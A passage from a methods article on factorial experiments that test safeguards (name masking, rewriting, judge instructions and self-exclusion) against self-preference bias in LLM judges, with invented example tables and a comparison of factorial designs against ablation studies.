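Synonym swaps can lower a judge's accuracy, because a judge that favors its own answers less will also reject some that are right. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the strongest harmful self-preference.

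In the heavier version, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference grew, although Mahbub and Feng had expected it to shrink further. They suggest that without a difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. In a further test, they attached the judge's reasoning to the rival's choice and the rival's reasoning to the judge's. The three stronger judges then chose the rival's correct option more often, so they still favored their own style even when it came with a conclusion they had rejected.

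The two versions differ in how much of the text changes, whose answer changes and which model does the rewriting. Any of these could explain the opposite results, so the results don't show that heavy rewriting always backfires. A judge asked to paraphrase an argument it considers wrong might also weaken it, and the human quality check was on the synonym swaps.

"Rewriting" is therefore too vague to be a factor level. A team should choose one of these:

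- Original text, with no changes.
- Light rewriting, in which an outside model replaces two words in every answer.
- Full rewriting, in which an outside model paraphrases every answer in one common style.

Judge paraphrasing doesn't belong on the list of safeguards, because the evidence suggests that it increases bias. With two levels per factor, the experiment can compare the original text with either light or full rewriting, but not both. The factor's name should include the type of rewriting, since we can infer little about one type from a result for the other.

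The rewriting should cover every candidate answer. Mahbub and Feng altered one answer in each pair, and they note that the effect of altering both is unknown. Altering only the judge's own answer is practical when comparing two models, but with a panel of eight, each judge would need a different set of texts. Each judge would also compare one altered answer with seven originals, so any trace of the alteration would show the judge which answer was its own.

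The rewriter should come from outside the panel and, if possible, outside the judges' families. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote all 90 proposals in a common style before anyone judged them. But Claude Opus 4.7 was a judge, so a family resemblance in the rewritten text could have favoured Claude. The "own" label still raised overall ratings by 0.20 points after the rewriting, so masking is evidently still needed even with full rewriting.

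The most likely accidental change is in length. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for its author and its position in the list. If length itself caused the improvement, shortening one model's answers by a fifth without changing the length of other models' answers would lower that model by about 0.4 places, a third of the average self-preference. The team should therefore instruct the rewriter to keep the original length, and should compare lengths afterwards for each model.

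Rewritten code can be checked more strictly than rewritten prose because it can be run. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs written by two Llama judges, ran the old and new versions on the same test cases, and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. For both judges, accuracy on their own faulty programs rose or stayed the same against every rival. Prose has no such test, so the team has to score the rewritten answers with its reference judges, as it does when measuring inflation.

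The team should rewrite each answer once, save the result and use the same copy in every cell with rewriting on. A fresh paraphrase for each cell would add random differences unrelated to the other safeguards. In cells with rewriting on and masking off, the label should still name the original author.

### Judge instructions

An instruction to the judge can be a list of criteria, a request to reason before deciding, a change to the form of the question, or a request to be impartial. Most of the evidence concerns the first three, and none of it suggests that a longer prompt is enough to remove self-preference.

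Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked the same judges to rank answers on overall quality alone. On a random 100 of their 620 questions, judges placed their own answers 1.26 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.36), compared with 1.22 on the full set with the criteria. The criteria had little influence on the rankings in general, as judges preferred the same answer in a pair with and without them 91.5% of the time. This is evidence against criteria as a safeguard, at least when they are as broad as "clinical utility" and "completeness".

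Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt much more. In the part of their study on answer correctness, they crossed three prompts, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models, for 60 cells. Each judge used the official solutions to decide whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. The prompts ranged from one that only stated the task to one that added detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and a larger set of examples.

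Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, so a typical judge made about 21 errors in 600 judgments. About 17 of those would be wrongly accepted answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest, a difference of only six. The effect would probably be larger on a task where judges make more mistakes.

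It also isn't clear which part of the long prompt made judges stricter, because it added the principles, the procedure and the extra examples all at once. A team that wants to test an impartiality request should vary only that request.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't look promising. Yang and colleagues tried this with four judges that had strong self-preference, and in some cases the bias rose slightly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used a setting outside the prompt to change how much internal reasoning the models did. They found no significant effect on accuracy or leniency, but did not measure self-preference.

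Yang and colleagues had more success with a different form of question. They had the same four judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. They reasoned that a familiar style would influence five specific comparisons less than one general impression. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three models must have been below 20%.

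Yang and colleagues describe their baseline as scoring each answer separately on the same five dimensions. If that is accurate, their method changed both the verdict format and the way judges combined the dimensions. Since the format affects self-preference, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from splitting up the judgment. A team that wants to use this method should make it a separate factor or use it in every cell.

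There is less evidence on asking judges to be impartial. In Ansari and colleagues' blind condition, every judge was instructed not to infer authorship, but judges still favoured their own answers. The instruction may have reduced this bias without eliminating it, but every blind judge received it, so its effect can't be isolated. The findings on unmentioned labels give another reason to doubt that asking is enough, because a judge may be unable to correct for an influence it doesn't detect.

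The instruction's wording has to make sense in every cell. "Ignore the model names" is useless when the names are masked, and "do not guess who wrote each answer" is odd when they are shown. Either sentence would change the instruction's meaning depending on whether masking is on, and that difference would appear in the analysis as an interaction. Something like "Judge each answer only on its content, whoever wrote it" works in both cases. It also avoids telling the judge that one of the answers is its own, which could prompt it to look for that answer.

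If the prompt is short, the extra paragraph might have an effect merely by making the prompt longer. To control for this, the "off" prompt could include a neutral paragraph of similar length, such as a description of where the questions came from. This takes little work and would let a team attribute any effect to the request itself with more confidence.

### Self-exclusion

Teams commonly keep a model from influencing its own result in one of three ways. They drop the model's vote on its own answer, have another judge cast that vote, or exclude every judge in the model's family. All three are sometimes called self-exclusion, but they remove different amounts of bias and have different side effects.

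Dropping the vote is the simplest safeguard, because the team can do it after the judges have finished, by calculating each model's average without its own vote. The effect depends on whether the judges score or rank the answers. In Ansari and colleagues' panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers more harshly than the other judges did but ranked them higher. Dropping its vote would therefore raise its average score by about 0.09 points but worsen its average rank by 0.28 places.

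In a ranking, the answers that the judge placed below its own stay one place too low after the team deletes the self-vote. The team can fix this by renumbering the remaining answers from 1 to K − 1, where K is the number of candidates. It could also remove the judge's own answer before the judge ranks the others, but that changes what the judge reads and requires new calls.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* includes the most direct comparison of rankings with and without self-votes. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked anonymised answers from the whole group, including their own. The researchers combined the rankings for each question twice, once with all the ranks and once treating each model's rank for its own answer as missing. Both times they used the Kemeny-Young method, which finds the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings.

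In 16 of 18 cases (six models on three sets of questions), models ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them. Removing the self-ranks changed the combined results by much less than this gap, usually by about a tenth of a place or less. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o changed most, dropping by about 0.3 places on each set. It lost first place on the mathematics questions, where its average position went from 2.25 to 2.51 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from 2.37 to 2.33.

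The researchers conclude that combining votes this way reduces the influence of self-preference, but any method of combining six judges' votes would do so, because a self-vote is only one vote in six. On the general questions, GPT-4o ranked itself 0.41 places higher than its peers ranked it, so removing its self-vote would have moved a plain average by 0.41 ÷ 6 = 0.07 places. The Kemeny-Young result moved by 0.31 places. For some other models, it moved less than a plain average would have, so the method can magnify or dampen a single vote. A factorial experiment should therefore use the same rule for combining votes in every cell.

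The versions with and without self-votes agreed about equally well with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of model answers. The version with self-votes did slightly better overall, possibly because a self-vote contains information as well as bias. With only six judges, dropping one may reduce accuracy about as much as it improves fairness.

Replacing the judge keeps the number of votes the same for every model. But the stand-in may be stricter or more lenient than the judge it replaces, and its vote counts only for some candidates. Using one stand-in for all self-votes at least makes this difference the same for every candidate. Mahbub and Feng recommend excluding the evaluated model from judging and suggest a majority vote among several decisive judges, which would reduce the effect of any single replacement.

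Neither method stops judges from favouring related models, a bias that Awuni and colleagues found in judges that never saw their own output. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found a possible case. All the answers in their exam task came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge. In every version of the prompt, at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. The task included no answers from other models, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be just as lenient towards other families.

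Ansari and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much family matters. Their panel had two models from each of four families. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each answer's own author, so it doesn't isolate favour between relatives. Combining it with the 1.22 places for exact self-preference, though, gives two equations. Let s be the number of places by which an author ranks its own answer above where other families put it, and t the same figure for the author's relative:

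(s + t) ÷ 2 = 1.27

s − t ÷ 7 = 1.22

The second equation contains t ÷ 7 because the relative is one of the seven judges the author is compared with. The solution is s ≈ 1.39 and t ≈ 1.16. On this estimate, a model favours its relative's answers almost as much as its own.

Dropping only the self-vote would then leave about half of the favouritism in place. With all eight votes, favour from the author and its relative improves an answer's average rank by (1.39 + 1.16) ÷ 8 = 0.32 places. Without the self-vote, the relative still improves it by 1.16 ÷ 7 = 0.17 places. Excluding the whole family removes the rest but reduces the panel to six. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats judges from other families as neutral, although each of them also favours its own answers.

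A team with several models from one family should therefore consider family exclusion as the "on" setting. Dropping the self-vote is enough when each family has a single judge, and it leaves the rest of the panel unchanged. Both are worth testing, but as separate named levels, because switching between them partway through the experiment would make the X effect an average over two different safeguards.

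## Running all sixteen combinations and reading the interactions

Statisticians call the full sixteen-cell experiment on four safeguards a 2⁴ design. The sixteen results below are invented. They extend the earlier four-cell example and are all for the same model.

| Safeguards on | Invented inflation, points | M | R | J | X | MR | MX | RX | MRX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
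| M | 9 | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| R | 8 | − | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| M, R | 7 | + | + | − | − | + | − | − | − |
| X | 4 | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| M, X | 3 | + | − | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| R, X | 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| M, R, X | 2 | + | + | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| J | 11 | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| M, J | 8 | + | − | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| R, J | 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | + |
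| M, R, J | 6 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| J, X | 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | + |
| M, J, X | 2 | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| R, J, X | 2 | − | + | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| M, R, J, X | 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

In the columns for single safeguards, a plus means on and a minus means off. The sign in an interaction column is the product of the signs for the safeguards in its name, so MR has a plus when masking and rewriting are both on or both off.

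To calculate an effect, add up the inflation in its plus rows, subtract the inflation in its minus rows, and divide by eight. For masking, the plus rows total 38 and the minus rows 50, so M = (38 − 50) ÷ 8 = −1.5. For the interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion, RX = (48 − 40) ÷ 8 = +1. The same steps give every other effect:

| M | R | J | X | MR | MX | RX | MRX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
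| −1.5 | −2 | −1 | −6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

Fifteen effects can be estimated from sixteen cells, and the table omits the seven interactions that involve J. All seven are zero here, though noise would make them slightly positive or negative in real data.

Every effect estimate uses all sixteen results. Any two columns are balanced, with each of the four pairs of signs appearing in four rows, so a large effect of self-exclusion doesn't affect the estimate for masking. According to *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), this balance lets analysts examine interactions of every order at the same time. In less balanced data, leaving one term out of the analysis changes the estimates of the others.

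### What the invented effects describe

The effect of judge instructions is the easiest to interpret, because they remove 1 point of bias regardless of which other safeguards are on. The effect of each of the other three depends on which safeguards it is combined with.

| Safeguard added | With no other | With M | With R | With X | With both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | −3 | | −1 | −1 | −1 |
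| R | −4 | −2 | | −1 | −1 |
| X | −8 | −6 | −5 | | −5 |

Masking and rewriting overlap as they did in the four-cell example, probably because both hide clues to authorship.

Self-exclusion removes most of the bias that masking and rewriting would otherwise reduce. In a panel of four equally weighted judges, dropping the self-vote lowers the model's average by a quarter of the gap between that vote and the average of the other three, so an effect of −8 means a gap of 32 points. Masking cuts that gap to 4 × 6 = 24 points, and rewriting cuts it to 4 × 5 = 20. In this kind of pipeline, the interactions with X therefore show how far another safeguard changes the gap between a model's vote for itself and its peers' votes for it.

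Removing self-votes still leaves 4 points of inflation, which must come from the other judges, perhaps through family resemblance or the reputation of a visible name. Masking and rewriting each take 1 point off this remainder, and together they take off 2, so their effects don't overlap here.

That last fact explains the three-way interaction of −0.5 in the table. The MR interaction is +1 when self-votes count and 0 when they don't, and half the difference is ½ (0 − 1) = −0.5.

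### Overlap, reinforcement and reversal

Two safeguards can interact in three ways that affect which to keep. The examples below are all invented, and the first row repeats the earlier four-cell one.

| Pattern | Neither | M only | R only | Both | M effect | R effect | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Mutual reinforcement | 12 | 11 | 10 | 5 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
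| Reversal | 12 | 9 | 8 | 10 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 |

When two safeguards overlap, each still helps when added to the other, so the team can keep the one that helps most for the resources it uses, then decide whether the second is worth adding. Some apparent overlap may come only from the scale used to measure inflation.

When two safeguards reinforce each other, the pair removes more bias than the sum of their separate effects. In the second row, masking removes 1 point alone but 5 when added to rewriting, so a team that tested it only alone might well drop it. Teams should keep or drop such safeguards together.

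In a reversal, a safeguard helps in one setting and does harm in another. Masking lowers inflation by 3 points alone but raises it by 2 when rewriting is on. Its main effect of −0.5 describes neither case, and the team should use rewriting alone because that combination has the lowest inflation. With two factors, the effect of masking is M − MR without rewriting and M + MR with it, where M is masking's main effect and MR is the interaction. These have opposite signs whenever the interaction is larger in size than the main effect.

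Walwyn and colleagues give a real example of reversal from a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. One kind of message was meant to improve smokers' capability to quit, and another their opportunity. Among the 1,310 smokers with results, 41% of those who received neither kind reported being abstinent a month later, compared with 43% for either kind alone and 31% for both.

The capability messages do harm only in combination, where the figure fell from 43% to 31%. Alone they may do nothing, because a rise from 41% to 43% is well within chance. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The main effect averages the two changes, ½ [(43 − 41) + (31 − 43)] = −5 points, so it suggests harm without showing that the harm depends on the combination.

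The best example of factors reinforcing each other comes from prompts, where they increase each other's damage. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, using 164 programming problems and five OpenAI models. With GPT-4o-mini, combining JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency lowered the score by 12.2 points more than the three separate effects predicted. Two GPT-4.1 models resisted this kind of damage, so an interaction found with one judge model may not carry over to another.

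They define the interaction differently from this section, as the result with all three constraints on minus the sum of the baseline and the three single effects. For M, R and X in the invented table, it would be 2 − (12 − 3 − 4 − 8) = 5, because the single effects add up to more than the total inflation. Measured the same way, the pairs contribute 2 (MR), 2 (MX) and 3 (RX), and the three-way part is −2. A large interaction of this kind therefore shows that the effects aren't additive, but it doesn't identify the responsible pair.

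Interactions have changed which components a team kept. In *Optimization of an Information Leaflet to Influence Medication Beliefs*, a factorial experiment on a leaflet for women with breast cancer, only one of five components, "patient input", had an important main effect. After looking at the interactions, the researchers also included diagrams, concerns and benefits, because these worked better in combination. They left out the side-effects component because it weakened the effect of the diagrams.

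In this example, the researchers counted any interaction with p < 0.1 as important. Five components have 26 possible interactions, so two or three would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if none were real.

### The effect at the setting a team will use

A main effect averages over all settings of the other safeguards, but a team will use only one of those settings. Suppose a team has already decided to exclude self-votes. The main effects are a 2-point reduction in bias for rewriting and a 1-point reduction for judge instructions. When self-votes are excluded, each reduces bias by 1 point, and instructions are far cheaper.

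The effects contain what the team needs to work this out. For masking with no other safeguard on,

M − MR − MX + MRX = −1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −3

and for masking on top of both rewriting and self-exclusion,

M + MR + MX + MRX = −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −1

J drops out because its interactions are zero. In general, an interaction has a plus sign if an even number of the other safeguards in its name are off, and a minus sign if that number is odd.

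A study's estimand is the exact effect it sets out to measure. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimands for factorial trials* that "the effect of treatment A" is not a complete estimand until it also specifies how treatment B is used. They list four possibilities: the effect of A without B, with B, with B given as in usual practice, and the effect of A and B together against neither. With rewriting and instructions off, the effect of masking is −3 without self-exclusion and −1 with it, and the effect of both together against neither is −9.

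Estimating a safeguard's average effect in usual practice requires weighting the other safeguards' settings by how common they are. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines main effects with any chosen weights on the other factors' settings, so the equal-weight average is one choice among many. In an invented example, if 80% of leaderboards excluded self-votes and half rewrote answers whether or not they excluded self-votes, the average effect of masking across leaderboards would be 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.2 instead of −1.5.

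Health researchers who build programmes from several components have turned these calculations into decision rules. According to Walwyn and colleagues, teams following the Multiphase Optimization Strategy (MOST) used to start with the components whose main effects were large enough, then reconsider each one in light of its interactions, and finally take cost into account. With the invented numbers, all four safeguards would pass the first step. Rewriting would be in doubt at the second, because its effect shrinks from −4 to −1 when masking and self-exclusion are also used.

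The recommended approach in MOST is now to compare the expected value of every combination directly, which is easy with sixteen cells. Suppose the team considers the cost of rewriting equal to 1.5 points of inflation and treats the other costs as negligible. With M, J and X on, rewriting lowers inflation from 2 points to 1, which is too little to justify the cost. With only M and J on, it lowers inflation from 8 points to 6, which is enough to justify it.

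### The dispute over main effects in clinical trials

Statisticians have argued since 1935 about whether main effects mean anything when factors interact. Jerzy Neyman started the dispute in the published discussion of a paper by Yates. Neyman thought experimenters want to know what a treatment does at a particular setting of the other factors, which he called a simple effect. In his view, a factorial experiment of ordinary size estimates simple effects poorly and has almost no chance of detecting interactions. He described a case in which a real interaction is not statistically significant, so the experimenter trusts the main effects, but the simple effects are quite different from them.

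The invented table can reproduce Neyman's case. Suppose each cell's inflation has a standard error of 1 point, with errors independent across cells. Each effect compares the mean of eight cells with the mean of the other eight, so its standard error is √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5. Masking's main effect of −1.5 is three standard errors from zero and looks reliable. The MR, MX and MRX interactions are each one standard error from zero, so an analyst would probably drop them. The analyst would then report that masking removes 1.5 points everywhere, when it removes 3 in one setting and 1 in the others. Comparing two cells directly avoids this mistake, but the standard error of that comparison is √2 ≈ 1.4, almost three times as large.

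Yates replied that nobody had claimed simple effects equal main effects. He added that only a factorial experiment can reveal the interactions that supposedly discredit it, and that researchers establish interactions over a series of experiments. Two years later he wrote that an experimenter who varies one factor and guesses the rest "is merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich".

The dispute reached medicine after 1978, when Richard Peto promoted factorial trials as a way to answer two questions with the patients needed for one. In 1989, Erica Brittain and Janet Wittes explicitly stated that the goal of such trials was to estimate the effect of each treatment given alone. A main effect is a biased estimate of that effect if the treatments interact.

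Later advice was more cautious. In 2002 Stephanie Green and colleagues argued that most trials aim to recommend one of the four combinations, and that studying interactions would require four times as many patients. They concluded that factorial designs might be unsuitable for most clinical trials.

Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) keep much of that caution in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*. In their view, one trial generally cannot do well at both testing two treatments efficiently and testing whether they interact. They recommend checking the main effects against a comparison of the separate groups, which is less precise but doesn't assume that interactions are absent. An interaction need not invalidate a result, they add, because the treatment still works if the interaction shows that the main effect understates its benefit.

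Others defend main effects as answers to a different question. *Partial factorial trials* cites reviews that say the main effect of A can be informative despite an interaction, provided the trial has the same mix of B and not-B as practice. Walwyn and colleagues go further, arguing that the bias comes from using a main effect to estimate a simple effect, not from the design itself. If the aim is to improve a package of components, main effects and interactions are both legitimate targets, and the experiment estimates them with equal precision.

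Interactions among safeguards will probably often be smaller than main effects, which makes them harder to detect even when both are estimated with equal precision. In the four-cell example, the interaction of +1 is half the size of masking's main effect of −2, so detecting it as clearly takes four times as much data. Green and colleagues' figure is right for an interaction of that relative size, and Walwyn and colleagues are right that equally large effects are equally easy to detect.

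Main effects also depend on how the experimenter labels the levels. *The marginality principle revisited* describes an exchange in which the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that relabelling can turn a main effect into an interaction, and John Nelder replied that such relabelling "may not make any practical sense".

A pure interaction can make sense for the two judge instructions mentioned earlier, "ignore the model names" and "do not guess who wrote each answer", if all that matters is whether the instruction fits what the judge sees. The same data show only an interaction with masking when the factor is defined as the wording, but a main effect when it is defined as whether the wording fits.

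Much of the dispute is about the experiment's purpose. A team with one leaderboard to run wants Neyman's simple effects, and should choose by comparing the combinations it could deploy. A researcher advising many teams with different pipelines has better reason to report main effects, as long as the interactions appear beside them. The common mistake is to report one kind of effect when the other is of interest. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* finds that many trials compare everyone on A with everyone not on A, although the real interest is in A alone or in A added to B.

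### Five of eight cells

Published experiments on LLM judges often include several safeguards without running all the combinations. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for reducing bias, using five judges. One strategy asks for each verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and calls a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another adds a five-part scoring rubric, a third asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth combines all three.

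Soumik calls the experiment factorial, and it does cross judges with strategies. But testing every combination of the three components would take eight cells, and Soumik ran five: none, each alone, and all three together. The table below shows how often two of the judges agreed with the benchmark's labels. "Expected" is the baseline plus the gain from each component alone.

| Agreement, % | None | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Expected for all three | All three |
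|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 53.5 |

On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions with human preferences, the bundle's agreement rate came within 2 points of the figure expected from adding the safeguards' separate effects, for both judges. Each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so these results are consistent with addition but can't rule out moderate interactions. Opposite interactions between different pairs of safeguards could also cancel out in the total.

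The untested combinations matter more on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 13 points, while the whole bundle raised it by only 4. The order swap or the rubric may have undone some of the benefit, but the experiment didn't test reasoning with just one of them, so a team couldn't tell which part of the bundle to remove.

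Soumik also found that with Claude the bundle produced fewer ties than the order swap alone (12.5% against 32.8%), and suggests that the stronger prompt made verdicts more consistent between orders. This is plausible, and running the combined prompt in a single order would help test it by showing how many ties the prompt produces before any swap.

The effect of the order swap reverses between benchmarks. It raised agreement for all five judges on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and lowered it for all five on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The rule for ties probably explains this. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie is often the right answer there, but on LLMBar it is always wrong. All these comparisons measure agreement with the labels, so they don't show how the bundle affects self-preference.

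### Two biases that do not add up

If a model writes the test questions, self-preference can enter an evaluation before any judging. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated this test-set bias from the evaluator's bias. Three models translated texts into English from four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. In the first condition, the models wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations. In the second, people wrote the texts and the models scored the translations. In the third, each model both wrote the texts and scored the translations.

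Xu and colleagues measured how much better a model ranked when it filled the role than when the other two models did. The figures below are in ranking places, with the sign changed so that a positive number means self-preference.

| Self-preference, places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Model scores the translations | 0.302 | 0.443 | 0.303 |
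| Sum of the two | 0.426 | 0.682 | 0.396 |
| Model does both | 0.261 | 0.294 | 0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the figures show no consistent pattern across models. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 did both jobs, they showed less bias than the sum of their biases from each job alone, and even less than from scoring alone. Claude showed more bias than the sum.

The significance test supports a narrower claim, that letting a model score its own test set adds bias. For all three models, it found more bias when the model both wrote and scored the texts than when it only wrote them. That increase could occur whether the two sources of bias overlap, add up or reinforce each other.

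It is hard to calculate an interaction for each model because the scoring condition used different texts from the other two, and Xu and colleagues caution that its results are not directly comparable. The apparent overlap for Gemini and GPT-4.1 could come from the change of texts. The missing fourth cell, with texts written by people and scored by the independent program, is not a problem, because no model writes or scores there and the measure is zero by definition. A factorial version would hold the languages, topics and lengths constant and change only the writer and the scorer.

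## Comparing the design with one-at-a-time ablation

Machine-learning researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an ablation study, in which they change only that component and attribute any change in the result to it. Testing four safeguards this way takes five cells, instead of the sixteen in a full factorial design. But the measured contribution depends on the system the researchers start from, and two sensible starting points can give very different answers.

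### Adding one safeguard or removing one

A team can start from a bare pipeline and switch on one safeguard, or start from the full pipeline and switch one off. The invented sixteen-cell table includes both sets of results. It shows inflation of 12 points with no safeguards and 1 point with all four.

| Safeguard | Fall when added to the bare pipeline | Rise when removed from the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
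| M | 3 (12 to 9) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| R | 4 (12 to 8) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| J | 1 (12 to 11) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| X | 8 (12 to 4) | 5 (1 to 6) |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

Adding each safeguard on its own to a setup with none gives reductions in inflation that sum to 16 points, more than the initial 12 points of inflation. Removing each on its own from the full set of four gives increases that sum to only 8 points. Using all four together actually reduces inflation by 11 points.

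Both columns are correct, but each measures something narrower than how much masking contributes. The adding column shows what one safeguard would do for a team that has none, and the removing column shows what a team that runs all four would lose by dropping one. The totals differ because the safeguards remove some of the same bias. The adding total counts this shared part once for every safeguard that could remove it, while the removing total mostly leaves it out because the remaining safeguards still remove it.

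When safeguards reinforce each other, the errors are reversed. Summing the effects of adding each safeguard alone understates their combined effect, and summing the effects of removing each one from the full set overstates it. In the earlier invented pair with inflations of 12, 11, 10 and 5, adding gives 1 + 2 = 3 points and removing gives 5 + 6 = 11, while the real fall is 7.

Running both forms of ablation takes ten of the sixteen cells and gives a rough check for interactions. Self-exclusion has an effect of 8 points alone and 5 when added to the others, so it must overlap with at least one of them, but the ten cells don't show which. A safeguard with the same effect in both columns may still have interactions that cancel out.

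Many papers instead add components cumulatively, keeping each one in place when they add the next. The falls always sum to the real total, but each component's share depends on its place in the order. Adding M, R, J and X in that order gives falls of 3, 2, 1 and 5. Adding X, J, R and M in that order gives falls of 8, 1, 1 and 1.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes a typical table of this kind. Accuracy rises from 61.2 to 66.2 with module A, to 67.2 when B is added, and to 67.7 when C is added. The draft's intended message is that A gives the largest gain and that B and C add smaller ones on top of it. The table supports that wording, but a reader could easily conclude that B is weak, when it might have raised accuracy by several points if it had been added first.

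Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four aids for an agent that sets up scientific simulations. They rejected one-at-a-time ablation, arguing that if two components help only in combination, neither adding nor removing single components reveals this. They are right about adding, since neither component would show a benefit on its own. But removing either one from the full set would show a loss, because the whole joint benefit disappears. The researcher could then count the same benefit twice.

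### The two forms on a real agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to LLM agents. One test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The bare agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.047 and the full agent 0.210, a gain of 0.163. The published cell scores give these results for the two forms of ablation:

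| Component | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 |
| Total | 0.283 | 0.204 |

Neither total matches the actual gain. Tool use has the largest effect partly because agents without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer. Memory seems to help the bare agent but harm the full one.

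The reversal may well be noise. In the single run, removing memory from the full agent raised the score by 0.044. When Liu repeated some of the cells with ten random seeds, removing memory lowered the average score by 0.007, from 0.177 to 0.170. The main effect of memory in the single run, averaged over all 16 pairs of cells, is −0.019. An ablation uses only one of those pairs, so noise in one cell can change the conclusion about a component.

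Much larger differences also occur. *NetAgent* (2026) describes an LLM agent that analyses network traffic, and reports how well it detected web attacks when its developers removed components one at a time. While the agent still had its classifier tools, removing its store of knowledge about attacks lowered F1 (an accuracy score out of 100) by 5.39 points, the smallest of the four changes. Without those tools, the same removal lowered F1 by 68.94 points. The knowledge and the tools can evidently substitute for each other, so a standard ablation with the tools in place would have made the knowledge look almost dispensable.

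### Precision for the same number of calls

A factorial experiment also gets more out of each call. Suppose a team can afford N calls in total, each result has variance s², and the errors are independent. (Reusing the same questions in every cell changes the calculation.)

In the full factorial, half the calls have masking on and half have it off. Masking's main effect is the difference between the two means, so its variance is

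s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N

The same N calls also serve the other three safeguards.

An ablation with k changes splits the calls into k + 1 equal groups, one for the baseline and one for each change. Each comparison uses only two of these groups, so its variance is

s²(k+1)/N + s²(k+1)/N = 2(k+1)s²/N

For four safeguards this is 10s²/N, or 2.5 times the factorial's variance.

Every comparison uses the baseline, so the team can improve on equal groups by giving the baseline more calls. The best split gives it √k times as many calls as each change. With four changes, the baseline gets N/3 calls and each change gets N/6, so the variance falls to 3s²/N + 6s²/N = 9s²/N. The table gives an example with an invented s of 40 points.

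| Design | Variance of an effect | Standard error with 6,400 calls | Calls needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, main effect | 4s²/N | 1.00 | 6,400 |
| One at a time, equal groups | 10s²/N | 1.58 | 16,000 |
| One at a time, larger baseline | 9s²/N | 1.50 | 14,400 |

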